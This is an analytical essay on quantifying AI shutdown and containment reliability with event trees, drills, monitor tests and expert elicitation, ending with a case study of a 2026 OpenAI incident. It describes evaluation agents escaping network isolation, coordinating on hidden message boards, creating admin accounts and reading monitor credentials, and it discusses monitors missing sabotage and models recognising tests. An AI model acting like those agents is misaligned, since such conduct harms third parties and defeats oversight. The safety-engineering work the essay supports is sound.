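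Perez had two language models from different laboratories classify about 1,400 entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms. In about 80% of the 1,213 incidents he kept, nothing stopped the system. Where a stop was possible but absent, usually nobody had the legal authority to order one in cases of informational, economic and societal harm. In cases involving physical harm or agentic systems, the technical means were mostly missing.

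The 80% cannot be used as the failure rate of the decide stage, because a database of reported harms will include few incidents that somebody stopped before they did damage, and many of its entries involve no on-call engineer. The finding about authority is more useful, because the person who notices a danger is often not the one who may act on it. California addressed this problem after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, when it began requiring refineries in the state to let any employee recommend a shutdown for safety reasons and to let the qualified operator in charge order one.

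### The 3% figure from aviation

Perez gives an example from aviation of a stop that crews can make and are required to make, but rarely do. A landing approach is unstable if the aircraft is outside limits on such things as speed and rate of descent when it is below a set height. Airline policy then requires the crew to abandon the landing and climb away to try again, which is called a *go-around*. According to Perez, crews go around in only about 3% of unstable approaches.

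Perez took the figure from Blajev and Curtis's *Go-Around Decision-Making and Execution Project* (2017), a report to the Flight Safety Foundation, which in turn took it from earlier work by Burin, Klinect and Pursey. That work found that 95% to 97% of crews in an unstable approach go on to land, so 3% to 5% go around. Perez's figure is the lower end of that range. Flight Safety Foundation's *Foundation Releases Go-Around Execution and Decision-Making Project Final Report* (2017) reports that about 4% of approaches are unstable. At these rates, about 40 of every 1,000 approaches would be unstable, and only one or two of those 40 crews would go around.

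Most unstable approaches end in an uneventful landing, so the 97% figure is not a rate of failure in the face of danger. Pilots told Blajev and Curtis that the criteria were unrealistic. Their report partly supports this view, concluding that the Foundation's guidelines may encourage go-arounds when the risk is very low. Go-arounds also carry risks, and crews reported that one in ten had a potentially hazardous outcome, such as exceeding the aircraft's performance limits.

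In an older Foundation study of 76 accidents and serious incidents during approach and landing, crews had begun a go-around in 17% of cases. Even this figure is not the rate at which crews react to real danger, because a timely go-around usually prevents the accident and so keeps the flight out of the sample.

An analyst should therefore not copy 0.97 into the decide stage of an AI event tree. The reasons behind the figure apply better to AI. Blajev and Curtis drew on a survey of 2,340 pilots and a smaller survey of managers. They found that the industry had come to accept non-compliance as normal, that pilots had little awareness of the risk, and that managers were not following up. Only 164 of the 880 visits to the managers' survey led to a completed form, which Blajev and Curtis took as a first sign of the managers' lack of interest.

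They suggest that automated alerts could be the most effective remedy. They also want airlines to set targets for compliance and follow up on every unstable landing without punishing the crew. An AI company could review dismissed pages in the same way, including those where nothing bad happened. Landing from an unstable approach became normal because it usually worked, and dismissing a page could become normal for the same reason.

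### Making the stop the default

Under a default-to-stop rule, the stop goes ahead unless staff establish in time that the alarm is false. Doubt and silence then lead to a stop. In the running example, this removes the late decisions but leaves the 5% of real alarms that the engineer wrongly dismisses, and the share of contained incidents rises from 0.57 to 0.63:

0.80 × 0.95 × 0.98 × 0.85 ≈ 0.63

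An automatic shutdown helps only if its timer runs out before the harm is done. If an engineer is paged at minute 4 and has 30 minutes to respond, the automatic default would stop the agent at minute 34. On the illustrative curve, 31% of engineers would still not have responded by then. If the page went out at minute 30, the same limit would not stop the agent until minute 60, which would be too late to help.

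A deadline could also change how people judge alarms. An engineer who has two minutes left and does not want to explain an unnecessary stop might dismiss an alarm that deserved more thought. If the rule raised the rate of wrong dismissals from the illustrative 5% to more than 14.5%, it would contain fewer incidents than having no default. Requiring evidence for each dismissal would make such an increase less likely.

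OpenAI adopted a rule of this kind for its own training runs and tests in August 2026, after its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) described the rule on 18 August, and OpenAI's technical report on the incident gave more detail. An AI monitor reads the models' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after concerning activity comes to light. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and those staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can conclusively determine within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

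The rule puts the burden of proof in the right place, since staff need evidence to let the activity continue but not to pause it. People still have to carry out the pause, though, so the rule won't stop anything if everyone sleeps through the alert. OpenAI was working on software to end tests when nobody answers, but described it as unfinished in its report.

If the notice and the decision each took the full 30 minutes, the pause would come an hour after the monitor detected the activity, and longer after the first dangerous act. That would be too late in the running example, with its illustrative hour. The 30-minute notice is a goal, and the monitor may usually be much faster, but a company with such a rule should calculate the worst case as well as the usual one.

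OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives "fully autonomous shutdown procedures for severe issues" as the end goal. OpenAI repeated the plan in a letter to two members of Congress, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI tells House Democrats it is building automated shutdown capability* (2026). The company is also writing clearer rules on who may stop a run and who may approve a restart.

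### Automatic stops and the price of false alarms

In the event tree, software that stops the agent at every alarm would contain 67% of incidents in the running example, compared with 63% under the default-to-stop rule. But it would also stop the agent for all 200 false pages. If each stop loses three hours of work, another illustrative figure, the company loses 600 hours a year to false alarms. If staff first clear 80% of the false pages and the default rule stops the agent for the other 40, it loses 120 hours.

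Accepting an extra 480 hours of interrupted work a year would contain about 0.13 more incidents a year, or one every seven or eight years. That works out to about 3,600 hours for each extra incident contained, which is reasonable if the incident would have exposed a hospital's patient records but far too much if it would have produced a few wrong invoices.

Who bears the loss also matters. In the running example, the stop order ends the work of one agent, so only one customer loses the three hours. If every alarm took down the whole service, it would be down for 600 hours, nearly 7% of the year, and managers would soon be under pressure to raise the monitor's threshold or switch off the automatic stop.

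The case for automation is stronger when time is short. On the same illustrative figures, an engineer who is paged at minute 30, with no default, and who wrongly dismisses 5% of real alarms would contain only 44% of incidents, while the automatic stop would still contain 67%.

Other industries already use automatic stops where an operator might be too slow. Perez describes how sensors and valves in a chemical plant bring the process to a safe state when a measurement crosses a threshold. Engineers commonly design these systems so that a loss of power or signal also triggers the stop. An AI company could do the same by halting any agent whose activity log stops arriving. Perez also argues that the safest design may sometimes be a machine that stops itself first and then calls a person.

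His examples also show the dangers. Abruptly cutting the power to a chemical process can cause the explosion or leak that the stop was meant to prevent, so the plant has to shut down in a set order. Attackers can also target the automatic system. In 2017, investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware written to reprogram the safety controllers. They discovered it only because it accidentally shut the plant down. In an AI service, anyone who learned what triggers the monitor could interrupt customers at will.

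An automatic stop is fast, but it doesn't help with incidents that the monitor misses. Axios reports that Anthropic has focused more on testing whether its AI monitors can spot sabotage than on automatic shutdown. In one set of tests, the monitors had ten chances to catch each of 40 simulated attacks. They caught only eight of the attacks every time and missed half of them every time, so an automatic stop connected to those monitors would have been unreliable.

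False alarms waste less time when a stop is easy to reverse. Suppose software pauses the agent whenever an alert pages the engineer, and staff lift the pause after half an hour in 80% of false alarms, while the rest still waste three hours each. The yearly loss would be 160 × 0.5 + 40 × 3 = 200 hours, again with invented figures. The agent does no further damage while the engineer decides, so a slow decision only loses working time.

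If staff release 5% of the real incidents by mistake, the share contained falls from 0.67 back to 0.63. In SPAR-H, extra time for a diagnosis divides the error rate by ten, so a longer pause could recover most of that loss, though it would also interrupt more work.

The company could also reserve automatic stops for the most severe alerts, as OpenAI intends to do. If 20 of the 200 false pages were in that class and staff handled the others under the default rule, false alarms would take up 20 × 3 + 36 × 3 = 168 hours a year. This figure is also invented. The improvement in containment would depend on how many real incidents the monitor classifies as severe at the start. Perez describes agents that drift beyond their task through steps that each look reasonable. An incident like that might not reach the severe class until most of the hour had passed.

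## Where the probabilities come from

Every probability in the running example is invented, so a company that wanted to use the tree would have to estimate its own. The best evidence comes from drills of the real stop mechanism. Tests of the monitor are weaker evidence because the testers have to make up the attacks, and incident records leave out incidents that nobody noticed. Where none of these sources can provide an estimate, the analyst has to ask experts.

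### What drills can prove

Suppose the company regularly orders a real stop of a harmless agent, and the stop works every time. This does not show that it never fails. If the command fails with probability p, the chance that n independent drills all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. The company can claim with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below p if a command that failed that often would have had at most a 5% chance of such a clean run:

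(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

| Claim at 95% confidence | Drills needed, with no failures | Time at one drill a week |
|---|---|---|
| failure rate below 10% | 29 | 7 months |
| below 5% | 59 | 1.1 years |
| below 2% | 149 | 2.9 years |
| below 1% | 299 | 5.7 years |
| below 0.1% | 2,995 | 57 years |

Dividing 3 by the failure rate gives nearly the same answers. A single failure raises the number of drills needed for the 2% claim from 149 to 236. The company is likely to get through 149 drills without a failure only if the command's true failure rate is well below 2%. At a true rate of 1%, the chance is only 22%.

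Drills alone cannot demonstrate failure rates as low as some industries require. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) cites a US aviation rule requiring failures that would prevent safe flight and landing to occur less than once per billion flight hours. Showing this by testing would take about three billion hours without such a failure, or more than 340,000 years of continuous flight.

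A fault tree can reduce the number of drills needed. Setting aside failures of the identity service, the stop command in the running example fails only if routes A and B both fail, which has an illustrative probability of about 0.05 × 0.08 = 0.004. Showing this directly would take 748 clean drills. Testing the routes separately would take 59 clean drills for route A and 36 for route B, and would support the claim with about 90% confidence. But multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the routes fail independently, which separate drills do not test.

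The drills must be independent too. An engineer could run the stop command a thousand times in an afternoon, but every run would use the same certificate and credential list. If the command fails mainly because certificates expire and credential lists go out of date, those runs would count for little more than one drill. Spreading the drills over several years avoids this problem, but the company will probably have changed the stop software in that time, so the early drills may no longer apply.

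### How a drill differs from the real event

A drill usually starts with an agent whose processes the company knows about, but a dangerous agent may have started programs that aren't in any register or overloaded the job controller. Companies also tend to run drills when the identity service is working. At Salem, both breakers worked properly two days before they failed to open.

The company could make its drills more realistic by having an employee start unregistered copies of a test agent and counting how many the checker finds. If the checker missed 3 of 20, its estimated miss rate would be 15%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 38%. The miss rate alone would not determine the tree's illustrative 0.15 for the verify stage, which also depends on how often a copy survives the stop.

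Unannounced drills at night would show how long the on-call engineer takes to respond to a page and log in. They would show less about the engineer's willingness to interrupt a paying customer, because anyone who suspects a drill can order the stop without worrying about the consequences. A failure rate for the decide stage estimated from drills would therefore probably be too low.

### Testing the monitor

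The monitoring appendix in Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 covers the AI monitor that watches Anthropic staff's use of Claude Code, the company's programming agent. It gives the monitor's *recall*, the share of simulated attacks that it flagged. The last column here, calculated from those figures, gives the lowest recall consistent with each result at 95% confidence, if the attacks are independent.

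| Simulated attacks | Number | Flagged | Recall is at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| subtle attacks, with tool results written by an older Claude model | 187 | 91% | 87% |
| simple attacks by an older Claude model, supplied by the UK AI Security Institute | 37 | 100% | 92% |
| attacks supplied by research trainees working with Apollo Research | 46 | 98% | 90% |
| real sessions that staff edited by hand to include an attack | 5 | 100% | 55% |

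The edited real sessions probably resemble a real attack most closely, but there were only five. Older models produced many of the other transcripts, and a newer agent might hide its actions better.

The monitor did much worse on the 40 simulated attacks that Axios describes, half of which it missed in all ten trials. Axios attributes these figures to Anthropic, but the monitoring appendix in the Opus 4.6 report does not include them. We cannot simply average them with the results in the table, because the attacks were different. The monitor would almost certainly miss an attacker who chose methods from the half it missed.

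The detect stage also needs more than high recall, because it succeeds only if a person is paged in time. Anthropic's monitor ran on at least 10% of code edits and commands for more than 90% of employees, though each check also covered earlier actions in the same session. It flagged about 10,000 items a week. Another model filtered out common false positives, and a researcher read summaries of the rest and about 20 full transcripts. Anthropic had not tested the filter. It repeated the same figures in its broader risk report for February 2026.

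The probability of detection is the product of the probabilities for all these steps. Suppose, for illustration, that the monitor covers 90% of dangerous sessions, flags 91% of those, the filter keeps 90% of the flagged ones, and the researcher recognises 90% of what is left:

0.90 × 0.91 × 0.90 × 0.90 ≈ 0.66

Using 0.66 instead of the illustrative 0.80 as the probability of detection would reduce the share of contained incidents from 0.60 to 0.50. Using the 91% recall would raise that share to 0.68.

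GovAI's *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents* makes the same criticism of the published figures. It recommends that companies report how much activity they monitor, how many simulated attacks reach human review, and how many of those the reviewers escalate. OpenAI reports that its monitor flags every transcript that employees flagged independently, but GovAI points out that this means little if employees notice only obvious misbehaviour.

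GovAI also wants companies to report the delay between an attack and its detection. These monitors work offline, reading transcripts after the agent has acted. An offline monitor with perfect recall could still fail the detect stage in the running example, where the page must go out within an illustrative ten minutes.

Testing one part of the system can give a misleading impression of the whole. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) covers its later Claude Mythos Preview model. Three days after the report's date, Anthropic corrected it to clarify that the red-teaming had covered one key component of the monitoring system, not the full system. Axios reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's monitoring and found several previously unknown vulnerabilities, some of which Anthropic has since patched.

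### Why a second monitor may add little

As with a second engineer, the miss rates of two monitors can be multiplied only if their misses are independent. If a monitor misses 20% of incidents and the company adds another like it, 4% of incidents (0.20 × 0.20) will escape both under that condition.

The 40 attacks can be used to check whether misses are independent. The monitor caught eight attacks in every trial and 20 in none, so it caught the other 12 in only some trials. Suppose it had an even chance of catching each of those 12. It would then catch an average of 8 + 6 = 14 attacks per trial, or 35%, and miss 65%. If misses were independent, the chance of missing the same attack in all ten trials would be 0.65¹⁰, or about 1.3%, but the monitor missed 20 of the 40 attacks (50%) in all ten.

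Running the monitor twice would reduce the miss rate from 65% to 57.5%, compared with 42% if the two runs were independent. More runs could not bring the miss rate below 50% as long as the monitor kept missing the same 20 attacks. Replacing the second run with a different monitor that used a similar model, similar instructions and the same logs would probably work somewhat better, but that monitor would miss many of the same attacks.

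In the running example, suppose that 15 of the 20 percentage points of missed incidents come from kinds of attack that this type of monitor never catches, and the other 5 come from chance. Adding a second similar monitor would lower the miss rate only from 0.20 to about 0.15, which corresponds to a β of roughly 0.75 in the beta-factor model. The share of contained incidents would rise to 0.635, compared with 0.72 if the two monitors' misses were independent. These figures are illustrative.

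The company would do better to choose a second monitor that uses different evidence. If the first reads the agent's reasoning, the second could look for unusual network connections. The company should then test both on the same attacks and count how many both miss, because that number can't be calculated from their separate miss rates.

### What incident records leave out

The tree also needs an estimate of how often dangerous incidents happen. If the company recorded four last year and incidents occur independently at a steady rate, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 1.1 to 10.2 a year. With the illustrative 40% of incidents not contained, that gives 0.4 to 4.1 failures a year, so the company can hardly tell from one year of records whether to expect a failure every two or three years or every three months.

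Records can also supply the probability for a stage. At the illustrative rates, the engineer would receive 16 real pages in five years. If the engineer failed to order a stop in time after two of them, the estimate for the decide stage would be 12.5%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2% to 38%. By then, the company would have changed its staff, monitor and agents.

Incident records include only the incidents that somebody noticed. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog commentary on the company's second such report, describes a case on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. An employee whose AI use was not monitored gave an agent an open-ended task. Because of old instructions, the agent started other agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted many jobs.

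Anthropic discovered the deletion because the jobs were gone. It believes that the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record to check this against. A similar agent that copied data without deleting anything might have left no sign, in which case the incident would never have entered the company's statistics.

ai.rud.is also gives the share of internal activity that Anthropic's monitors sampled. For one large class of requests involving tools, it was 0.2%. If an incident consisted of 100 such requests and the monitor sampled each independently, there would be an 18% chance that it read even one of them. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* reports that the company has since extended its offline monitoring to most other internal use of its most advanced agents, so these rates may already be out of date.

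A single fault can disable both a safeguard and the record of its failure. From May 2025 to April 2026, the filters that block dangerous biological content were off for the contractors who rate Anthropic's models. The setting that turned off the filters also turned off the logging of what they would have flagged. According to TNW's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic later had another model search the transcripts, and that model marked 1,197 as high risk. All but 62 of these came from the company's own teams or from deliberate tests. Staff read the 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse.

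Anyone counting log entries during those eleven months would have found no flagged conversations. The later review could correct that count only because Anthropic had kept the transcripts. Such searches can be very large, judging by the title of TNW's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. The four models had reached the open internet.

Testers can provoke dangerous behaviour instead of waiting for it, but the resulting rates may not apply to normal use. ai.rud.is reports that the UK AI Security Institute ran one cybersecurity challenge 122 times with several models, and that in ten runs (8%) the models acted against real targets on the internet. The institute had deliberately allowed internet access and removed normal safeguards, so the 8% cannot serve as the rate for a company that keeps its safeguards on.

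A model that behaves well in tests may also have recognised them as tests. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on Opus 4.6 and agreed that the risk of catastrophe from sabotage was very low but not negligible. It was less confident in Anthropic's tests of the model's behaviour, partly because the model may have known it was being tested. METR also knew of some minor misbehaviour that those tests had not caught.

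### Asking experts

When there are too few drills and incidents to estimate a probability from, the analyst can ask people who know the system. *Expert elicitation* means doing this in a structured way, so that the answers depend less on who speaks first or most confidently. Murray and colleagues use the IDEA protocol ("investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate"). Each expert first studies the question and gives a private estimate. The experts then compare their estimates and reasons, discuss the differences, and privately estimate again. The analyst combines the second set of estimates.

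Each expert gives a most likely value and the low and high ends of a range. For the verify stage in the running example, the question might be, "If the engineer orders a stop in time and the command works, what is the chance that a copy survives and the checker misses it?" Experts could each interpret a vaguer question, such as "How reliable is the checker?", differently.

Suppose five engineers give most likely values of 0.05, 0.10, 0.15, 0.20 and 0.40. The median is 0.15 and the mean is 0.18. Using the mean instead of the median lowers the share of contained incidents only from 0.60 to 0.58, but the engineer who answered 0.40 may know something the others don't, perhaps that the checker cannot read the task queue in the second region. If so, the others should revise their estimates, because averaging the first answers would lose that information.

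Discussion cannot correct a mistake that all the experts share. Engineers who built the stop software together may all have forgotten the same kind of process, and their agreement would then look like evidence that their estimate is right. The analyst can test whether the experts' ranges are too narrow by including questions with known answers, such as how often last year's drills failed. Murray and colleagues are also exploring language models as estimators, because few people are expert in both AI and the particular risk. They first check the models' answers against those of human experts. But several copies of one model would be even more likely than close colleagues to share a mistake.

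### Carrying the uncertainty through the tree

The result should have a range too. Suppose the experts in the running example agree on these ranges for the probability that each stage fails. The last column shows how the result changes when one stage's probability varies across its range and the others stay at their original values. The figures are illustrative.

| Stage | Original value | Range | Share contained |
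|---|---|---|---|
| detect | 0.20 | 0.05–0.50 | 0.71 to 0.37 |
| decide | 0.10 | 0.03–0.40 | 0.65 to 0.40 |
| execute | 0.02 | 0.005–0.10 | 0.61 to 0.55 |
| verify | 0.15 | 0.05–0.50 | 0.67 to 0.35 |

If all four stages are at the good end of their ranges, the company contains 0.95 × 0.97 × 0.995 × 0.95, or 87%, of its incidents. If all are at the bad end, it contains 0.50 × 0.60 × 0.90 × 0.50, or 14%. With four incidents a year, it would contain an average of about 3.5 a year in the first case and 0.5 in the second.

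The stop command is the easiest stage to drill, but the range of its estimated probability affects the result least. In this example, the company would learn more from testing the monitor and the checker than from drilling the command another hundred times.

*Monte Carlo simulation* estimates which values between the extremes of 0.14 and 0.87 are more plausible. It draws a random value for each stage, calculates the result, and repeats the process thousands of times. The analyst has to choose how likely each value within a stage's range is. A triangular distribution is common; it is highest at the most likely value and falls in a straight line to zero at each end of the range.

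If each stage were drawn independently from a triangular distribution that peaks at its original value, the middle 90% of results would run from about 0.30 to 0.61. The average would be about 0.45, well below the original tree's 0.60, because the ranges extend much further towards failure than towards success. Putting the most likely value for each stage into the tree therefore does not give the average result, and here it makes the company look considerably safer than the average does.

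The simulation's result also depends on whether the experts' errors are independent. If the four values are drawn separately, an estimate that is too optimistic about the monitor will often be offset by one that is too pessimistic about the engineer. But if the same experts are too optimistic about everything, the errors add up. Drawing all four values from the same percentile of their distributions, so that they are good or bad together, would widen the 90% interval to 0.21–0.74. Neither method is obviously right, and an analyst could report both results.

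Running the simulation a million times instead of a thousand gives a more precise calculation of what the chosen ranges imply, but it does not make the ranges more accurate.

### Published models of AI risk

Several researchers have applied these methods to AI, but to much larger questions than whether one company's shutdown procedure works. Murray and colleagues' survey of earlier work does not mention a fault tree or event tree of any real developer's shutdown procedure, and none of the four models described here is one.

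*A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) presents a fault tree for a catastrophe caused by an AI that has become far more intelligent than humans by repeatedly improving itself. The catastrophe requires all six conditions under an AND gate: such an AI is possible, somebody creates the AI that starts the self-improvement, containment fails, people fail to give it safe goals, it does not make its own goals safe, and nothing deters it. "Containment" here means any measure that keeps the AI from gaining the power to dominate the world.

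Barrett and Baum took the structure of their fault tree from published literature and assigned no probabilities because they considered many of the values highly uncertain. In the part of the tree about making an AI's goals safe, they sometimes did not know whether a failure needed all of the causes below it or only one, so they labelled those gates "AND/OR?". They suggest calculating the tree each way and perhaps assigning a probability to each version.

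Uncertainty about how failures combine can matter more than the probabilities assigned to them. In explaining the containment branch, Barrett and Baum first join two failures with "or": limits on the AI's self-improvement fail, or containment of the resulting superintelligence fails. In the next sentence, they join them with "and". For illustration, if the two failures were independent and each had a probability of 0.5, containment as a whole would fail with probability 0.75 with "or" and 0.25 with "and".

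*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) offers a general framework and workbook for assessing how an AI system could harm society. Assessors start from aspects of the system, such as its capabilities and what it can access, and trace how each could lead to harm. The inputs are the assessors' judgements, informed by tests and other evidence. Wisakanto and colleagues argue that analysts cannot calculate an AI's failure rate from the known failure rates of its parts, as they can for a power grid, because a neural network does not divide into parts of that kind and its behaviour can change with each update.

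They therefore ask for likelihood and severity in broad bands, for example by order of magnitude. A band shows how coarse the judgement is, without a stated confidence such as 90%. Broad bands suit rare catastrophes, where the difference between one in a thousand and one in a million matters a great deal, but they would be less useful for the stages of a shutdown. In the running example, detect, decide and verify all have illustrative failure probabilities between 0.1 and 1, so all three would fall in the same band and the company could not tell which to improve.

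Murray and colleagues, mostly at the AI safety organisation SaferAI, model how much harm people might do with AI. They have mainly applied the method to cyberattacks, where they multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the probability that an attempt gets through all its steps, and the damage from a successful attempt. Experts estimate these quantities first for attackers without AI, then for attackers using an AI with a given benchmark score. Monte Carlo simulation combines the estimates into results such as the probability that damage in a year exceeds a given amount.

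The resulting interval expresses the experts' uncertainty about the scenarios in the model. It doesn't cover scenarios that nobody included, or the possibility that a benchmark score is a poor guide to what attackers can do. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that there is little data on harm caused by AI to check such models against, but they argue that numerical predictions are easier to prove wrong than verbal ones. If a model predicts ten times as much damage and the damage does not change, somebody can find the mistake.

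A preprint posted in June 2026 combines a fault tree with an event tree to estimate the probability that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070. It covers six threats, including self-improvement, deception and subverted kill switches, with two or three barriers against each. The preprint multiplies the probability of each threat by the probabilities that its barriers fail, then adds the six results. The inputs came from surveys and other published expert opinion, and the simulation drew them from triangular distributions 1,000 times. The median estimate was 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%.

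This interval is very narrow for a question on which one of the preprint's sources gives estimates from 10% to 80%. This is probably mainly because the simulation draws every input independently, so high and low values largely cancel when it adds up the six threats. In the preprint's sensitivity analysis, setting the starting probabilities of all six threats to their lower limits gives 8.2%, and setting them to their upper limits gives 17.9%. Both results are well outside the 90% interval, even though the experts could easily be wrong about all six threats in the same direction.

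The interval also depends on the preprint's assumptions that the barriers fail independently and that the threats hardly overlap. These assumptions may not hold, because an AI that deceives its developers might well also seek power and tamper with its kill switch. The range of 11.3% to 14.4% therefore shows only how the result varies when the inputs vary separately within the chosen ranges, and does not give 90% confidence that the true probability lies between those limits.

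The preprint also finds that better or worse shutdown mechanisms would change the risk by only about 5% to 6% of its value, largely because the tree includes the hardware failsafe and the redundant kill switches as barriers against only one of the six threats, the one in which an AI subverts them. A working kill switch might also stop an AI that was accumulating resources or deceiving its developers, and adding it to those paths would increase the calculated effect of shutdown mechanisms.

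## An incident set against the trees: OpenAI, May to July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal evaluations got past the network controls meant to isolate them and entered Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's technical report, published on 26 August, records what staff noticed and did and when, often to the minute, so an analyst can follow a real response through the event tree.

The running example assumes, for illustration, one hour between the first dangerous act and lasting harm. In this incident, more than six weeks passed between the first observed sign of trouble and the entry into Hugging Face, and staff had several chances to stop the agents. Describing the response takes five passes through the tree.

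### Five passes through the event tree

| Pass | What happened | Stage that failed |
|---|---|---|
| around 26 May | A team saw an agent using an unsanctioned message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission. The activity continued. | detect |
| 27 June | On-call staff investigated an alarm and advised that stopping the run was not required. | decide |
| 5–8 July | Staff took a compromised service offline and revoked the agents' credentials. Evaluations resumed on 7 July, and agents reached the internet again on 8 July. | verify, then hold |
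| 19–20 July | An alarm led staff to stop the evaluation and cut off network access, eight days after agents had entered Hugging Face. | detect |
| 23–29 July | Staff reported the model family shut down by 23 July, stopped training and inference on the main model and its derivatives on 25 July, and found and shut down one more saved version on 29 July. | verify |

The first row depends on where detection ends, which in the running example is when a page reaches somebody who can order a stop. By that rule, detection failed. The team saw the activity in May, but OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response still did not know about the message board or understand what the agents' communication meant.

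Detection worked on 27 June, when responders traced suspicious scanning inside the research network to a cybersecurity evaluation and found that its agents were using an internal service as a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* treats this and the May sighting as the main missed warnings.

The third pass got further than the first two. Heavy traffic from the agents crashed the service on 4 July, eight days after they first gained administrator access to it. Staff took it offline the next day, rebuilt it and blocked the routes they knew about. Three attempts to reach outside addresses through the rebuilt service failed on 6 July, but another succeeded at 00:06 UTC on 8 July. That was about three hours after the start of the earliest runs examined in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026),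 a review by two METR employees and a colleague from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation.

Execution had therefore worked against the known routes, but nobody had established that there were no others. The hold stage in the running example requires a named reviewer to approve any restart. OpenAI did approve this restart, according to METR, but based its approval on an incomplete check. US Representative Greg Casar (2026) complains in a letter to OpenAI's chief executive that the company let evaluations continue after both alarms. His complaint is slightly unfair about the second response, since OpenAI paused a number of evaluations before restarting them.

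A monitoring tool raised the alarm at 12:03 UTC on 19 July, and responders began stopping the runs at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud infrastructure. They also read stored credentials, including some for the monitoring tool's sensors. The fault-tree rule for parts that an agent can influence would set that tool's probability of failure to 1 from then on.

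The stop itself was thorough. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 repositories that agents had used for messages. Ending the runs alone would have left these accounts and repositories active.

By the end of 20 July, OpenAI had contained the agents but had not shut down the models. Staff reported the shutdown complete by 23 July, but finding the last saved version, which OpenAI describes as "low-traffic", took six more days. This is the verification failure in the running example, where a shutdown is reported complete but a copy has been missed.

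None of these passes ended the attack on Hugging Face. METR found that a large share of the agents, including all those it had identified as the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment, around 01:30 UTC on 12 July. It suspects that an outside process killed them but does not know which one. Hugging Face locked out the rest on 13 July. An analyst who treated the end of any attack as a successful response would wrongly credit OpenAI's safeguards with an apparently accidental shutdown and with Hugging Face's lockout.

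### Several chances, one weakness

In the running example, each pass through the tree has an illustrative 40% chance of failing to contain the agent. If a slow incident allowed three independent passes, the chance of all three failing would be 0.4³, or about 6%. A company might conclude from this that slow incidents pose little risk to it.

OpenAI's first three passes all failed. One incident cannot prove that the failures were dependent, but the report suggests that all three happened because knowledge did not pass from one group to the next. The team in May knew about the message board, and the responders in June found it again. The leaders handling the July outage still treated the problem mainly as a compromised server, and the rebuild wiped the board only as a side effect.

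A different decision on 27 June might not have been enough, because the response would still have had to pass the execute and verify stages, where the July attempt failed within three days. A stop in late May could have achieved more. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates the start of training for a new, "highly persistent" model to 11 June. OpenAI confirms that the model behind most of the intrusion trained while the message board and internet access were available. A fix in May would have come before that training began.

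### What the trees would have shown beforehand

An analyst would have found some of these weaknesses by asking the ordinary questions about any safeguard, without knowing what the agents later did.

OpenAI meant to keep its agents off the internet and, in most evaluations, apart from one another. Both barriers relied on one internal service that supplied software packages to many runs, had its own internet connection and gave the runs a shared credential. If, to use invented figures, each barrier failed 5% of the time and β were 0.8, both would fail together about 4% of the time, 16 times as often as if they failed independently. A fault tree would have shown the service as a minimal cut set of one event, like the identity service in the running example.

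Applying the same exercise to detection would have exposed a gap in coverage. Before the incident, OpenAI's AI monitors read models' reasoning in many training runs and most internal coding work, but not in these evaluations. "The monitor does not cover this workload" would have been a basic event with a probability of 1.

The decide row of the stage table must list a person, a threshold and a time limit. OpenAI writes that on-call staff "advised" that a stop was not required, but does not say whose decision it was. An analyst filling in the table in April, before the incident, would have found the decision rights missing and had to ask for a name.

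Verification would have needed a criterion too, such as "no agent in these runs can reach the internet by any route". Staff can test this by letting a supervised agent search for a way out before the real runs restart. The test can miss a route, especially if the real runs use more agents or more capable ones. OpenAI is now developing automated tests of this kind.

### What they would probably have missed

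According to METR, about 1,200 runs exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files between 8 and 13 July, and about 700 joined the attack. OpenAI had designed the runs to be separate, so treating them as independent would have seemed safe, and an analyst would probably have drawn the tree for one agent in one run.

Suppose that each of 1,200 isolated runs has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding a way out, another invented figure. On average, 1.2 runs escape. If the runs can share what they find, the chance that at least one finds a way out is still 1 − 0.999¹²⁰⁰, or about 70%, but all 1,200 can then use it. The expected number of escapes rises from 1.2 to about 840. Testing one agent at a time could measure the one-in-a-thousand chance correctly without revealing this increase.

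The agents were not independent in other ways either. METR estimates that more than 90% of the 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours before the attack quickly joined in. Some risked failing their own tasks to run experiments whose results would help the others. An analyst who assumed that each agent would pursue only its own score would have had no reason to include this behavior in the analysis.

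Sharing also undermines the hold stage. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a newer agent with the same task and a larger budget, so ending the first run would not have ended its work. On 19 July, agents based on a different model used material left over from the earlier activity to regain administrator access. Lu's advice to disable saved material before a restart applies here, but the company also has to look for such material outside the run it stopped.

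An analyst would probably also omit the second pass, which began when evaluations restarted, because an event tree has no loops. On 6 July, with the service rebuilt and the credentials revoked, the analyst would have marked the incident as contained and ended the tree there. The analyst can represent what followed by making "evaluations restart after a containment" an initiating event with its own tree. That tree should have higher failure probabilities than the first, because whatever defeated the first set of controls may have left both tools and training behind.

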